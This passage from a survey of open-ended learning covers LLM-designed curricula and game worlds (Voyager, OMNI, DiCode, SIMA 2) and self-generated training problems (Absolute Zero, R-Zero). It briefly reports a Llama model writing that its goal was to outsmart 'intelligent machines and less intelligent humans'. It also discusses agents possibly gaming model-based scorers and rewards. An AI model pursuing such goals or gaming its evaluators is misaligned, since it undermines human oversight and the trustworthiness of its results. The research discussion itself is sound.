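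The result shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal in a game with long chains of prerequisites, but it is weaker evidence about the ability to invent tasks. Choosing tasks at random is a particularly weak baseline here, as random instructions were in ATLAS, where they mostly referred to things that did not exist. A curriculum designed by hand was a stronger baseline, but the agent still found fewer items with it than with GPT-4's curriculum. Wang and colleagues point out that a hand-designed curriculum ignores the agent's current situation. An OpenAI team had earlier trained a Minecraft agent with a curriculum based on success rates, though only over a list of items that people had picked.

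Without its critic, Voyager found about 17 items, 73% fewer than with it. The critic determines when a task is finished, so without it Voyager has no reliable way to choose between moving on and trying again. The critic still made mistakes, and sometimes failed to treat string from a spider as evidence that the agent had beaten the spider. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write code reduced the number of items found to less than a fifth of the full system's total. Removing either the game's feedback or the error messages from the prompts also made Voyager worse.

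Voyager needed human help to build a house and a Nether portal, projects outside the item tree. The version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used could not process images, so Voyager's critic could not judge the shape of a structure. A person took over either the scoring, by criticising each attempt, or the choice of tasks, by dividing the project into steps.

### How much the model already knew

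Wang and colleagues say that Voyager's curriculum draws on internet-scale knowledge inside GPT-4. Web pages about Minecraft describe which items lead to which, so a model trained on them doesn't have to discover the order. The prompt also encouraged this order. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which presents a later version that can see images, notes that Voyager's instructions focus on collecting resources from wood to diamond.

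GPT-4 sometimes proposed a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game it was playing, and it tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. These errors show only that it was relying on rough knowledge of Minecraft, which experience then corrected.

None of the ablations separates this knowledge from a more general ability to choose useful tasks. An ablation could do so by renaming the items and changing the recipes, so that the agent would have to work out the tech tree from its own experiments. If the curriculum then did little better than random choice, most of its original success would have come from human players' knowledge of the game. A language model would have no such knowledge to draw on in a field that people have not already explored.

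### Diamonds without invented goals

Other agents reached diamonds without choosing their own tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of each action, and uses it to improve its policy. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or an adaptive curriculum. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, while several other strong algorithms got no further than the iron pickaxe.

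One of Dreamer's creators told Scientific American that the route to diamonds is a long chain of milestones, from collecting wood and making a crafting table to digging deep underground. The goal stayed fixed, but each milestone brought the next within reach, so the game's structure served partly as a curriculum. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned a world model from recorded experience and practised inside that model, using a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent had used.

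A diamond is only partway up Minecraft's item tree, but the game runs too slowly for most laboratories to train agents much longer. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), some of whom also built Kinetix, created a fast alternative called Craftax. They first rewrote Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, to run up to 250 times faster. In this version, Craftax-Classic, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 90% of the best possible reward after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

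*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent trained on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps. Its gains began to shrink at around 10 billion steps. A copy of the agent saved at that point found a diamond in only 35% of a large sample of games, and 69% of the games ended in lava. By the end of training, the agent obtained almost every achievement on the short, fixed list in each game, but it still had trouble with the last two, eating a plant and collecting a diamond.

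The full version of Craftax adds spells, armour and a dungeon, for a total of nine floors. Its 67 achievements are worth 226 points in all. *The Craftax Benchmark* reports that one of the game's creators got every achievement in a single game, after about five hours of play. AI agents made slow progress at first. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) put the best one at 18% of the maximum, and as late as February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* noted that no trained agent was known to have got beyond the first four levels.

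Cornelisse (2026) then reported in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* that an agent trained with PPO scored 162, or 71% of the maximum, using a network with a memory of earlier steps. The agent started with no knowledge of the game and used no human examples. After 20 billion steps, it could make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level.

Cornelisse ran an untrained network through 1,000 games to see how much of this an agent might discover by accident. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of them, and 53 of the 67 achievements never occurred. The trained agent must therefore have reached most of its achievements in stages, with each new skill making others possible. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) notes that the standard Craftax test allows only a billion steps. Longer training may therefore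 account for much of the jump from earlier scores. This is encouraging evidence that an apparent plateau can reflect too little training, but it doesn't show that progress can continue indefinitely, because the designers wrote the list of achievements and the maximum score is 226 points.

### Stronger agents, and whether their experience lasts

Most language-model agents since Voyager have, like it, stored experience as notes or programs and kept the model's weights fixed. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes one that also turns failed attempts into remedies for later plans. The agent improved results with several language models, but it was tested on a fixed set of tasks.

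A closer successor to Voyager is *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which agents choose a goal each morning of the game and review the day at dawn. Three agents play in separate worlds. They share working programs immediately and combine their written lessons into a common store every two days. Yuan and colleagues ran groups for 30 game days on the hard setting with four different language models. Groups using each of the four models obtained obsidian, and groups using three of the models reached the Nether. A reimplementation of Voyager with one of these models did neither in 10 runs of three agents, so a newer language model alone did not get Voyager's design that far in that time. Yuan and colleagues also gave one group's accumulated knowledge to a new group with a different model, which then survived and explored better.

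Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) test such claims more strictly in *MC-EvoBench*. They point out that an agent may do better later because it still holds a useful tool or because its new location is favourable. Their test therefore resets the world and inventory and keeps only the agent's stored experience. It then compares the agent's performance using experience from a related task with its performance using the same experience in shuffled order, experience from an unrelated task, or no experience. Voyager's test in a new world did not include unrelated experience as a control.

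The tested method showed no stable benefit from related experience. It did not help on either of two tool-making tasks, and a small gain with different kinds of wood depended on one of five random starting conditions. However, many runs failed to collect wood or make the first items. In a separate test of basic ability, the best agent passed only 8.4% of stages on average, compared with 1.5% for an agent that did nothing. An agent that can seldom collect wood has little chance to benefit from lessons about tools, so the result is a warning about how to measure progress and only weak evidence about stronger agents.

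*SIMA 2* (2025) comes closer to the original hope for generated tasks because practice changes the agent's weights. The agent, from Google DeepMind, plays many 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The researchers put it in ASKA, a game it had not trained on, and first let it practise a fixed set of tasks. By training on its own attempts, it learned to find unfamiliar objects and put out a campfire. The researchers then had Gemini, Google's language model, set the tasks, and the agent learned more skills and made progress in the game. Generated tasks can therefore improve an agent's weights as well as its notes, but progress through a game again has an end point.

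### After the dragon

The agents that advanced furthest up Minecraft's technology tree received one goal from people. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, told four copies of a general-purpose coding agent to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents had Mineflayer, a shared memory and the game's chat, but no curriculum or ready-made skills. They agreed on roles within 15 minutes and lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour 42 minutes. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

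The four agents learned during the run, though their weights did not change. One agent found a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command 19 minutes in, and all four later used a function that avoids it, in 655 programs altogether. The dragon killed them 69 times while they worked out rules for the fight. About 21 hours in, one agent realised that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and found that the team could climb up to the crystals on stacked dirt and punch them.

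Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew a lot about Minecraft, that the game was set to easy, and that Mineflayer reveals things a human player can't see, such as blocks behind solid rock. They ran the experiment once. Two hobby projects also reported dragon kills in 2026. One gave its agent 37 high-level tools, and the other used a fixed world on the peaceful setting.

None of these agents has a published record of gaining new abilities after running out of things to unlock. The nearest thing to a test is the Gemini team's session, which continued for about a day after the dragon died. The players ran only 56 programs in that day, compared with an average of about 100 an hour before. Nobody had asked them to do more, so they may have been able to, but reaching the top of the tree did not by itself produce a new goal. A setback can have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's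 *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in which OpenAI's model got further than other AI systems but retreated to farming after an exploding monster killed it.

Further progress in Minecraft would probably have to come from building, where it is still difficult to score what an agent makes. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) offers a partial answer. The company trained a model on internet video by treating a later frame as the goal of what came before it, so each video supplies many goals without anyone writing a reward. Given a picture of a wall or tower, the model tries to make the world match it. People still choose the pictures. An agent that chose its own would have an endless list of building tasks with a score attached, but most would be arbitrary piles of blocks, and it would need some way to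 recognise the few worth learning to build.

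## Language models as designers of game worlds, 2023 to 2026

An agent that can attempt anything in a large world needs a way to skip pointless tasks. Earlier systems used formulas for this. POET, for example, ranked new courses by how much they differed from existing ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that every such formula ends up rewarding differences that don't matter, because an agent can satisfy a measure of novelty with many behaviours that differ only superficially. Selecting tasks the agent can learn doesn't solve the problem, since a household robot might keep learning slightly different ways to arrange silverware and never learn to cook.

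Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so the output of a model trained on their writing may be a rough guide to which tasks are worth learning. They call a model used this way a *model of interestingness*.

### Two filters

OMNI first looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It tests the agent regularly and keeps a fast and a slow running average of its success rate on each task. If success on a task has just risen from 10% to 30%, the fast average is above the slow one, and OMNI selects the task more often. It gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, and it counts falls as well as rises, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. A task stuck at 50%, such as a T-shaped maze with a hidden goal, scores close to zero.

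OMNI then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model classifies the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the selection weight of each task classified as boring by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, with its survival elements removed. They kept 15 of the game's own tasks and added 90 repetitive versions, such as collecting between two and ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always failed. They ran each method ten times, for 100 million training steps per run, and counted a task as learned at a success rate of 20%.

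| How the system chose tasks | Original tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent trained with GPT-3's help also learned more of the repeats, although it seldom practised them. Practising the repeats evidently added little to what an agent could learn from the original tasks.

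GPT-3's choices of task worked almost as well as a list of correct answers supplied by the experimenters, but the experimenters had designed the boring tasks to be easy to spot. GPT-3 also coped when they reworded tasks or joined two together, so it can recognise a repeated task in a different form. The experiment did not test whether it can predict which unfamiliar skills will turn out to be stepping stones, which is much harder.

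In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote a checkable success condition for each. For slicing a potato, the simulator had to list the potato as sliced. After a million steps, agents had typically learned 13 of these tasks to a success rate of 60%. Agents given random tasks learned two with a learning-progress curriculum and none without it. However, each agent was tested only on tasks from its own method, and random tasks could involve up to ten unrelated steps. The comparison therefore does not separate the agents' ability from the difficulty of their tests.

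Zhang and colleagues expected a model of interestingness to become unreliable if someone trained a task generator to maximize its ratings, since the generator would learn to produce tasks that the model wrongly rated as interesting. They suggested correcting the model with new human judgements as often as necessary.

### Worlds written as code

The kitchen stayed fixed, but *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had the language model write the surroundings too, as Python code for a physics simulator. The system keeps an archive of solved and failed tasks, which starts with three task descriptions. In each round, it picks a task from the archive at random, shows the language model the most similar ones, and asks for a new task that can be learned. The model describes the task in English, then writes code that builds the world, moves its parts, gives out reward and ends the attempt.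 If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.

In a second query, the language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is dull. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the language model may simplify the world or change the reward before the system records a failure.

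The language model also writes a separate test of success. For a task such as running forward, the robot might earn reward for speed at every step, while the test checks only whether it has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit flaws in it. A misunderstanding of the task could still affect both the reward and the test, because the same model writes them. Faldor and colleagues also tried using models to judge success from images, but found those available in 2024 too inaccurate.

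In their longest run, which lasted 200 rounds, the researchers trained no robot and assumed that every task would be solved, to see what tasks the language model would generate. It started from three simple tasks, none of which contained a moving object, and went on to generate tasks such as kicking balls at moving targets, operating levers and delivering objects across several rooms.

The researchers measured diversity with a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. They reduced each task's list to two numbers, plotted the tasks on a grid and counted the occupied cells. Over three runs, the full system filled more cells than versions without the archive or without any request for interesting tasks. This count measures how varied the texts are, so two tasks can land in different cells and still require the same skill, such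 as fetching an object indoors and fetching one outdoors.

Faldor and colleagues also trained robots in five short runs. In the run they describe most fully, robots solved 16 tasks and failed six, and the second query rejected one more. The system adapted to these results. Robots had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the language model combined the two, and a robot learned to cross that bridge as well. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

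For these runs, the researchers extended ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new and solved environments, by also requiring that a language model judge each task interesting. The count rose throughout the runs, which continued as long as their resources allowed, and they called this a new high point for the field. But the run described above contained only 23 tasks, which is too few to reveal a plateau. The original POET took about 20,000 iterations to level off, although iterations and tasks aren't equivalent units.

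The evidence about the learner is even weaker. Each task had its own specialist robot, as in POET, and nobody trained one policy on all the tasks or tested it on held-out ones. Faldor and colleagues thought a generalist would be straightforward to train with more computing power. The robot had only six actions, which let it move, turn, jump or stand still, so it could not have done many of the tasks that code can describe.

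### A definition with an observer in it

If a language model's opinion decides whether a task is interesting, it is reasonable to ask whether "open-ended" can have a precise meaning at all. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, published in 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one based on prediction. A system produces a series of things, X₁, X₂ and so on, which may be game levels, trained agents or scientific papers. An observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the item that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its average over chance events. The system is open-ended to this observer if it meets two conditions:

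- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: for every T and all earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that some later item will always be harder to predict, however much the observer has seen. The second means that seeing more of the history always makes a given item easier to predict. In physics, for example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations surprising and quantum mechanics more so, but reading the work in between makes each later step less surprising.

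A viewer watching random static on a television can learn that every pattern of dots is equally likely, but static has no novelty because the picture an hour from now is no harder to predict than the picture a minute from now. If someone keeps switching to a random channel instead, each switch may surprise the viewer, but the series isn't learnable because the earlier channels contain no information about the next one. The multiplication template lacks novelty, as static does, because its millionth problem is no harder to predict than its tenth.

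Hughes and colleagues' definition accounts for interestingness only through the choice of error measure, since an observer is interested in whatever it is trying to predict. For example, a student who reads papers for their methods will ignore their fonts.

They applied the definition to existing systems. They judged AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to be open-ended for expert players, who could not foresee its new strategies but played better after studying them. It was also narrow, since self-play at Go can't discover anything outside Go. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on 25 billion variants of the games in XLand, a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for about a month of training. After that, novelty began to level off, which they attributed to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. POET was also open-ended, because its mutations kept producing unfamiliar courses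 that resembled their parents closely enough to learn from.

Language models did not qualify as open-ended because they were trained on a fixed collection of data. An observer able to model that collection would eventually have nothing left to learn from their output. People may still find the models endlessly surprising because human memory is limited. Someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would have a similar experience, until they reached an article, such as one on the chain rule, that relied on something they had forgotten.

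This conclusion depends on the training data staying fixed. Hughes and colleagues accepted that regularly retraining a model on new data weakens the argument, and that letting a model build on its own earlier output, with an outside check on its validity, might do the same. The conclusion doesn't cover language models that developers now train on newly generated tasks.

### Whose surprise, and for how long

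One objection to this definition of open-endedness is that it depends on the observer as much as on the system. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in a self-taught Go program. A casual player would be surprised by its moves, but would at some point find them too strange to learn from. The same training run is therefore open-ended for an expert, who can keep learning from new moves, but not for the other two.

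Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective once the observer and the error measure are fixed in advance. An experimenter could ask people to predict what a system will do next and record how their errors change. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, but they leave this question open. By reasonable observers they mean those whose predictions approach an ideal form of inductive reasoning.

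The novelty condition always requires another item that is harder to predict, so no experiment, however long, can show that a system is open-ended without limit. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system *finitely* open-ended if it is open-ended up to some time limit, as AdA was for a month.

The definition poses a more practical difficulty for anyone who wants a supply of training tasks, because the observer need not be the learner. In the 200-round run of OMNI-EPIC, people could have watched a stream of surprising and instructive game worlds although no robot was learning anything. The definition allows the learner to be its own observer, which brings it closer to addressing whether more training will help. Even then, meeting the definition doesn't guarantee all-round ability. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat strong Go programs modelled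 on AlphaZero.

### Levels that build on one another

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) is stronger evidence about the learner, because it tests a single agent on a game that people designed. Its method, DiCode, uses the open language model Qwen3-235B to write practice levels for Craftax, the Minecraft-like game with nine floors. Each level is a program that sets the starting world and possessions, specifies a goal, and can change rules such as how much damage a monster does.

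DiCode creates a new level by varying an old one. It chooses from levels that the agent completes at least half the time and whose existing variations, if any, the agent completes less than a quarter of the time. It favours levels with high learnability. A language model receives the old level's description and the agent's recent success rates, then writes the variation. In one early level, the agent had to make iron armour with workbenches already in place and materials nearby. Once the agent had mastered it, the language model removed that help and extended the goal. The agent's average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50% throughout.

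Craftax rewards easy actions such as eating, so an agent could collect those rewards and ignore a level's goal. The language model would then wrongly treat the level as too hard. DiCode therefore gives a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the ordinary game.

The researchers trained agents for 2 billion steps in each of eight runs, always spending a fifth of the steps on the ordinary game. They then tested the agents on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. DiCode's agents averaged 48.6 points, 17% more than the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and reached the second floor below ground in 32%, compared with 9%. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games, while no other method's agents defeated any.

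The best alternative to DiCode was ordinary training without a curriculum. Prioritised Level Replay and sampling for learnability did no better, but they could choose only among terrain layouts and could not change the order in which a player must acquire tools and skills. The researchers also tested which parts of DiCode mattered by removing or weakening them.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
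| Full system | 48.6 |
| Random choice of the level to vary | 46.4 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training | 41.6 |
| Language model sees neither the old level nor the agent's results | 41.1 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that varied game worlds were not enough by themselves. A language model that wrote levels without information about the agent's performance did not help. Nearly all the benefit also disappeared when the language model could only set goals. Choosing which level to vary had little effect on the average, but without it, success against the gnomes fell almost to zero.

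The absolute scores are still low, at about a fifth of the game's 226 points. Cornelisse's agent scored 162 without generated levels, after training for ten times as many steps. DiCode may therefore have helped its agents reach the same skills sooner, but only a much longer run would show whether it also raises the level at which they stop improving. The DiCode researchers note that the fixed game engine limits what the language model can invent, and suggest adding a measure of learning progress like OMNI's so that the agent doesn't keep returning to levels decided by luck.

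### Choosing tasks by watching the agent

A learnability score based on success rate is zero for an agent that loses every match, even if the agent is one mistake away from winning. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) gave a small video-language model recordings of agents fighting StarCraft battles and had it choose the agents' next task. In one recording, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose from zero to about 80%.

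Each curriculum had 16 tasks. The researchers then trained the agents further on three battles that had not appeared in any curriculum. Agents from the video-guided curriculum reached win rates of 84%, 76% and 53% on the three battles. When the model chose tasks from written information alone, the win rates were 0%, 21% and 51%, so the video made a large difference in the first two battles. Agents trained on a random series of tasks won 59% of the time in the second battle and 49% in the third, while those trained with Prioritised Level Replay had win rates close to zero in all three.

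The model picked from a fixed list of battles and could not create new ones, so this was a test of selection. Agents trained directly on each test battle, with settings tuned for it, still did better on two of the three. Pantè and colleagues point out that finding those settings took about a hundred times as much simulated experience for each battle.

### Practice in generated video worlds

Code-written levels need a simulator that a program can control, which commercial games rarely provide. DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent works without one, playing through a screen, keyboard and mouse. When the agent practised in ASKA, a Viking game unfamiliar to it, Gemini suggested tasks that seemed achievable from the current situation, then scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 counted as success. *SIMA 2* reports that the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed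 with people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

The clearest measurements come from the fixed set of ASKA tasks, which included gathering berries and sleeping in a shelter. Over successive rounds of training, SIMA 2's score rose above 50 on every task and exceeded human players' scores on some. The same rubric supplied the training reward, so the agent may have partly learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to do the tasks. The team wrote that such an agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly, but results on a fixed set can't show how long Gemini could keep finding useful ones.

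DeepMind has also begun to replace the game itself with a world model, Genie 3, which generates a scene from a text description or picture and updates it in real time as an agent presses keys. The technology has improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the previous version, Genie 2, kept its worlds consistent for up to a minute, and that most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The SIMA 2 team put their agent in realistic towns and landscapes made by Genie 3, and it found its way to places they named, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team judged this from examples and did not measure a success rate.

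Google DeepMind (2025) announced that SIMA 2 had also improved itself in newly created Genie worlds, but gave no figures. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, DeepMind acknowledges that the agent has a short memory and still struggles with tasks that take many steps. An agent would need these longer tasks once it had mastered the simple ones.

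A generated video world also makes scoring harder. In OMNI's kitchen, a line of code could check whether the potato was sliced. Genie 3 produces only pictures, so a second model has to judge from the pictures whether the task was completed. Any task it can't judge reliably is of little use for training.

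## Language models that write their own training problems, from 2025

A maths or coding problem needs only some text and a way to check the answer, not a simulated world. A language model can therefore write problems, attempt them and train on the results, much as Alice set tasks for Bob in the asymmetric self-play of 2017. Most later systems follow the pattern of two from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Both start from models that have learned from large amounts of human text, so the "zero" in their names means only that nobody supplied problems or answers for this last stage of training.

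### One round of the loop

The *proposer* writes a problem, the *solver* attempts it several times, and a verifier marks the answers. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. One model can play both roles, or two copies can take one each.

Suppose the proposer writes three problems and the solver attempts each one eight times. The solver gets all eight answers right on the first problem, four on the second and none on the third. R-Zero and several later systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out those rewards are. Only the second problem changes the solver, because the rewards for the other two don't vary. If a right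 answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the second problem's rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1.

The proposer learns from the same counts. For each problem, R-Zero gives it a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solver's success rate, so the rewards for the three problems are 0, 1 and 0. Only the second is above the average of one third, so the update makes the proposer more likely to write problems like it. Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − p otherwise.

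| Right answers out of eight | Proposer's reward in R-Zero | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward, like learnability, peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for problems that the solver can barely solve. Both rules depend on correct marking, and the two systems get their reference answers from very different sources.

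### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built every problem from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. One such program sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 20. This gives three kinds of problem:

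- *Deduction*: given the program and the list, predict the 20.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the 20, find a list that produces it. Any list that works counts as correct.
- *Induction*: given a description and several lists with their results, write the program. The verifier tests it on further lists that the solver hasn't seen.

The proposer doesn't need to supply the answer to a deduction problem, because Python computes it. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses certain risky modules, or gives different results when run twice. Training began with a single program that returns its input. From then on, the proposer received six earlier problems each time, with an instruction to write something different. Its programs became more complex and more varied during training, although neither was part of the reward.

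Zhao and colleagues used one model for both roles and updated it on both at every step, for 500 steps. They measured a problem's difficulty from eight attempts, but compared the solver's rewards with the average for all problems of the same kind. A problem that the solver always gets right can therefore still affect its training, unlike in the GRPO example.

They then tested the model on coding and maths problems that people had written. The table groups the results by starting model, and each starting model has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). "Coder" is a version that its developers had trained further on code.

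| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 curated maths problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated maths and science problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
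| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points, but their model started from the coder version and the previous best started from the plain version. Starting from the plain version, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than a model trained on the 57,000 curated problems. Self-written problems worked much better with the coder version, raising its maths score by 15.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the curated coding problems.

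Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a coder model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. All three used the same method, so the plateau depended on the learner. But each also had a proposer of its own size, and the smallest proposer may have written worse problems.

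Training the proposer made only a small difference. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the average score reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8. Most of the gain over the starting score of 39.8 therefore came from practising on varied, correctly marked problems, and only a little from learning to choose them.

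In one worrying case, a Llama model devising a problem with this method wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight, even if they don't need people to write their problems.

### R-Zero: the majority answer as the truth

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a model, a challenger that wrote maths problems and a solver that answered them, and trained them in turn. Python can't mark an answer to a maths problem written in ordinary language unless somebody has already worked out the correct one, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct.

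In each round, the challenger first trains against a frozen solver, which answers each question ten times. The challenger loses reward for questions whose wording closely resembles others in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, earning reward when it gives the majority answer.

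The filter also removes many badly written questions, because the answers to them tend to vary. In a one-round comparison, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 30.4 to 24.3 without the filter, although the maths score fell by less than a point.

Huang and colleagues ran three rounds with four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The table gives the models' average scores on seven sets of maths problems written by people.

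| Model | Before | With an untrained challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

All four models' average maths scores were still rising in the third round, but three of the models made most of their gains in the first. Qwen3-4B gained 5.5 points in round one and only 1.0 in the next two together. Its scores on some tests fell. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American maths competition, it rose from 6.2% to 9.2% after one round and then dropped to 4.3%. Huang and colleagues also averaged its maths results with three tests of general reasoning, and that average slipped from 34.9 to 34.6 in the third round.

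The challenger learned to write harder questions. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, judged against reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's accuracy also dropped sharply during training each time the challenger supplied a new set of questions.

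But the solver's votes became less reliable as the questions became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the majority answer was correct on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. If six of ten attempts make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the official answer, and training pushes the solver away from the four correct attempts. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Huang and colleagues regard the decline as a possible limit on the method.

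The R-Zero paper also tests whether self-written problems help when human-written ones are available. A model trained first with R-Zero and then on a human-labelled maths collection scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the collection alone.

### New ability or better use of old knowledge

A model's score can rise because training gave it new abilities or because it now uses its existing abilities more consistently. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at each test problem. If it occasionally finds the answers that the trained model gives on its first attempt, then training has mostly made those answers more frequent. Zhao and colleagues scored a single answer per problem, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations, but several other comparisons suggest that more consistent use of existing abilities explains much of the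 gain.

The developers of Qwen2.5-7B also released an instruction-following version, which averages 46.7 on Zhao and colleagues' tests. Absolute Zero brought the base model to 46.8. Self-play therefore got the model about as far as the developers' own later training did, which is impressive without human-written problems, but it didn't take the model much further. It is also hard to see how 500 steps of Python puzzles could have taught the coder model enough mathematics to gain 15 points.

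R-Zero's figures support the same conclusion. A majority vote can only select an answer that the solver already gives. After three rounds of training, the solver still answered only 61% of the first round's questions correctly in a single attempt. The official answers to those questions, chosen by majority vote from ten attempts by an early version of the solver, were right 79% of the time.

If these methods mainly bring out existing ability, they should do little for a model whose developers have already brought it out. In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) tested Absolute Zero and R-Zero on such models, giving each method the same number of training examples. The methods raised average maths scores by at most 1.6 points on an instruction-following Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.9 on one with 8 billion. On two models already trained extensively in reasoning, three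 of the four scores fell. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, but they fit the other evidence.

### Rewarding variety

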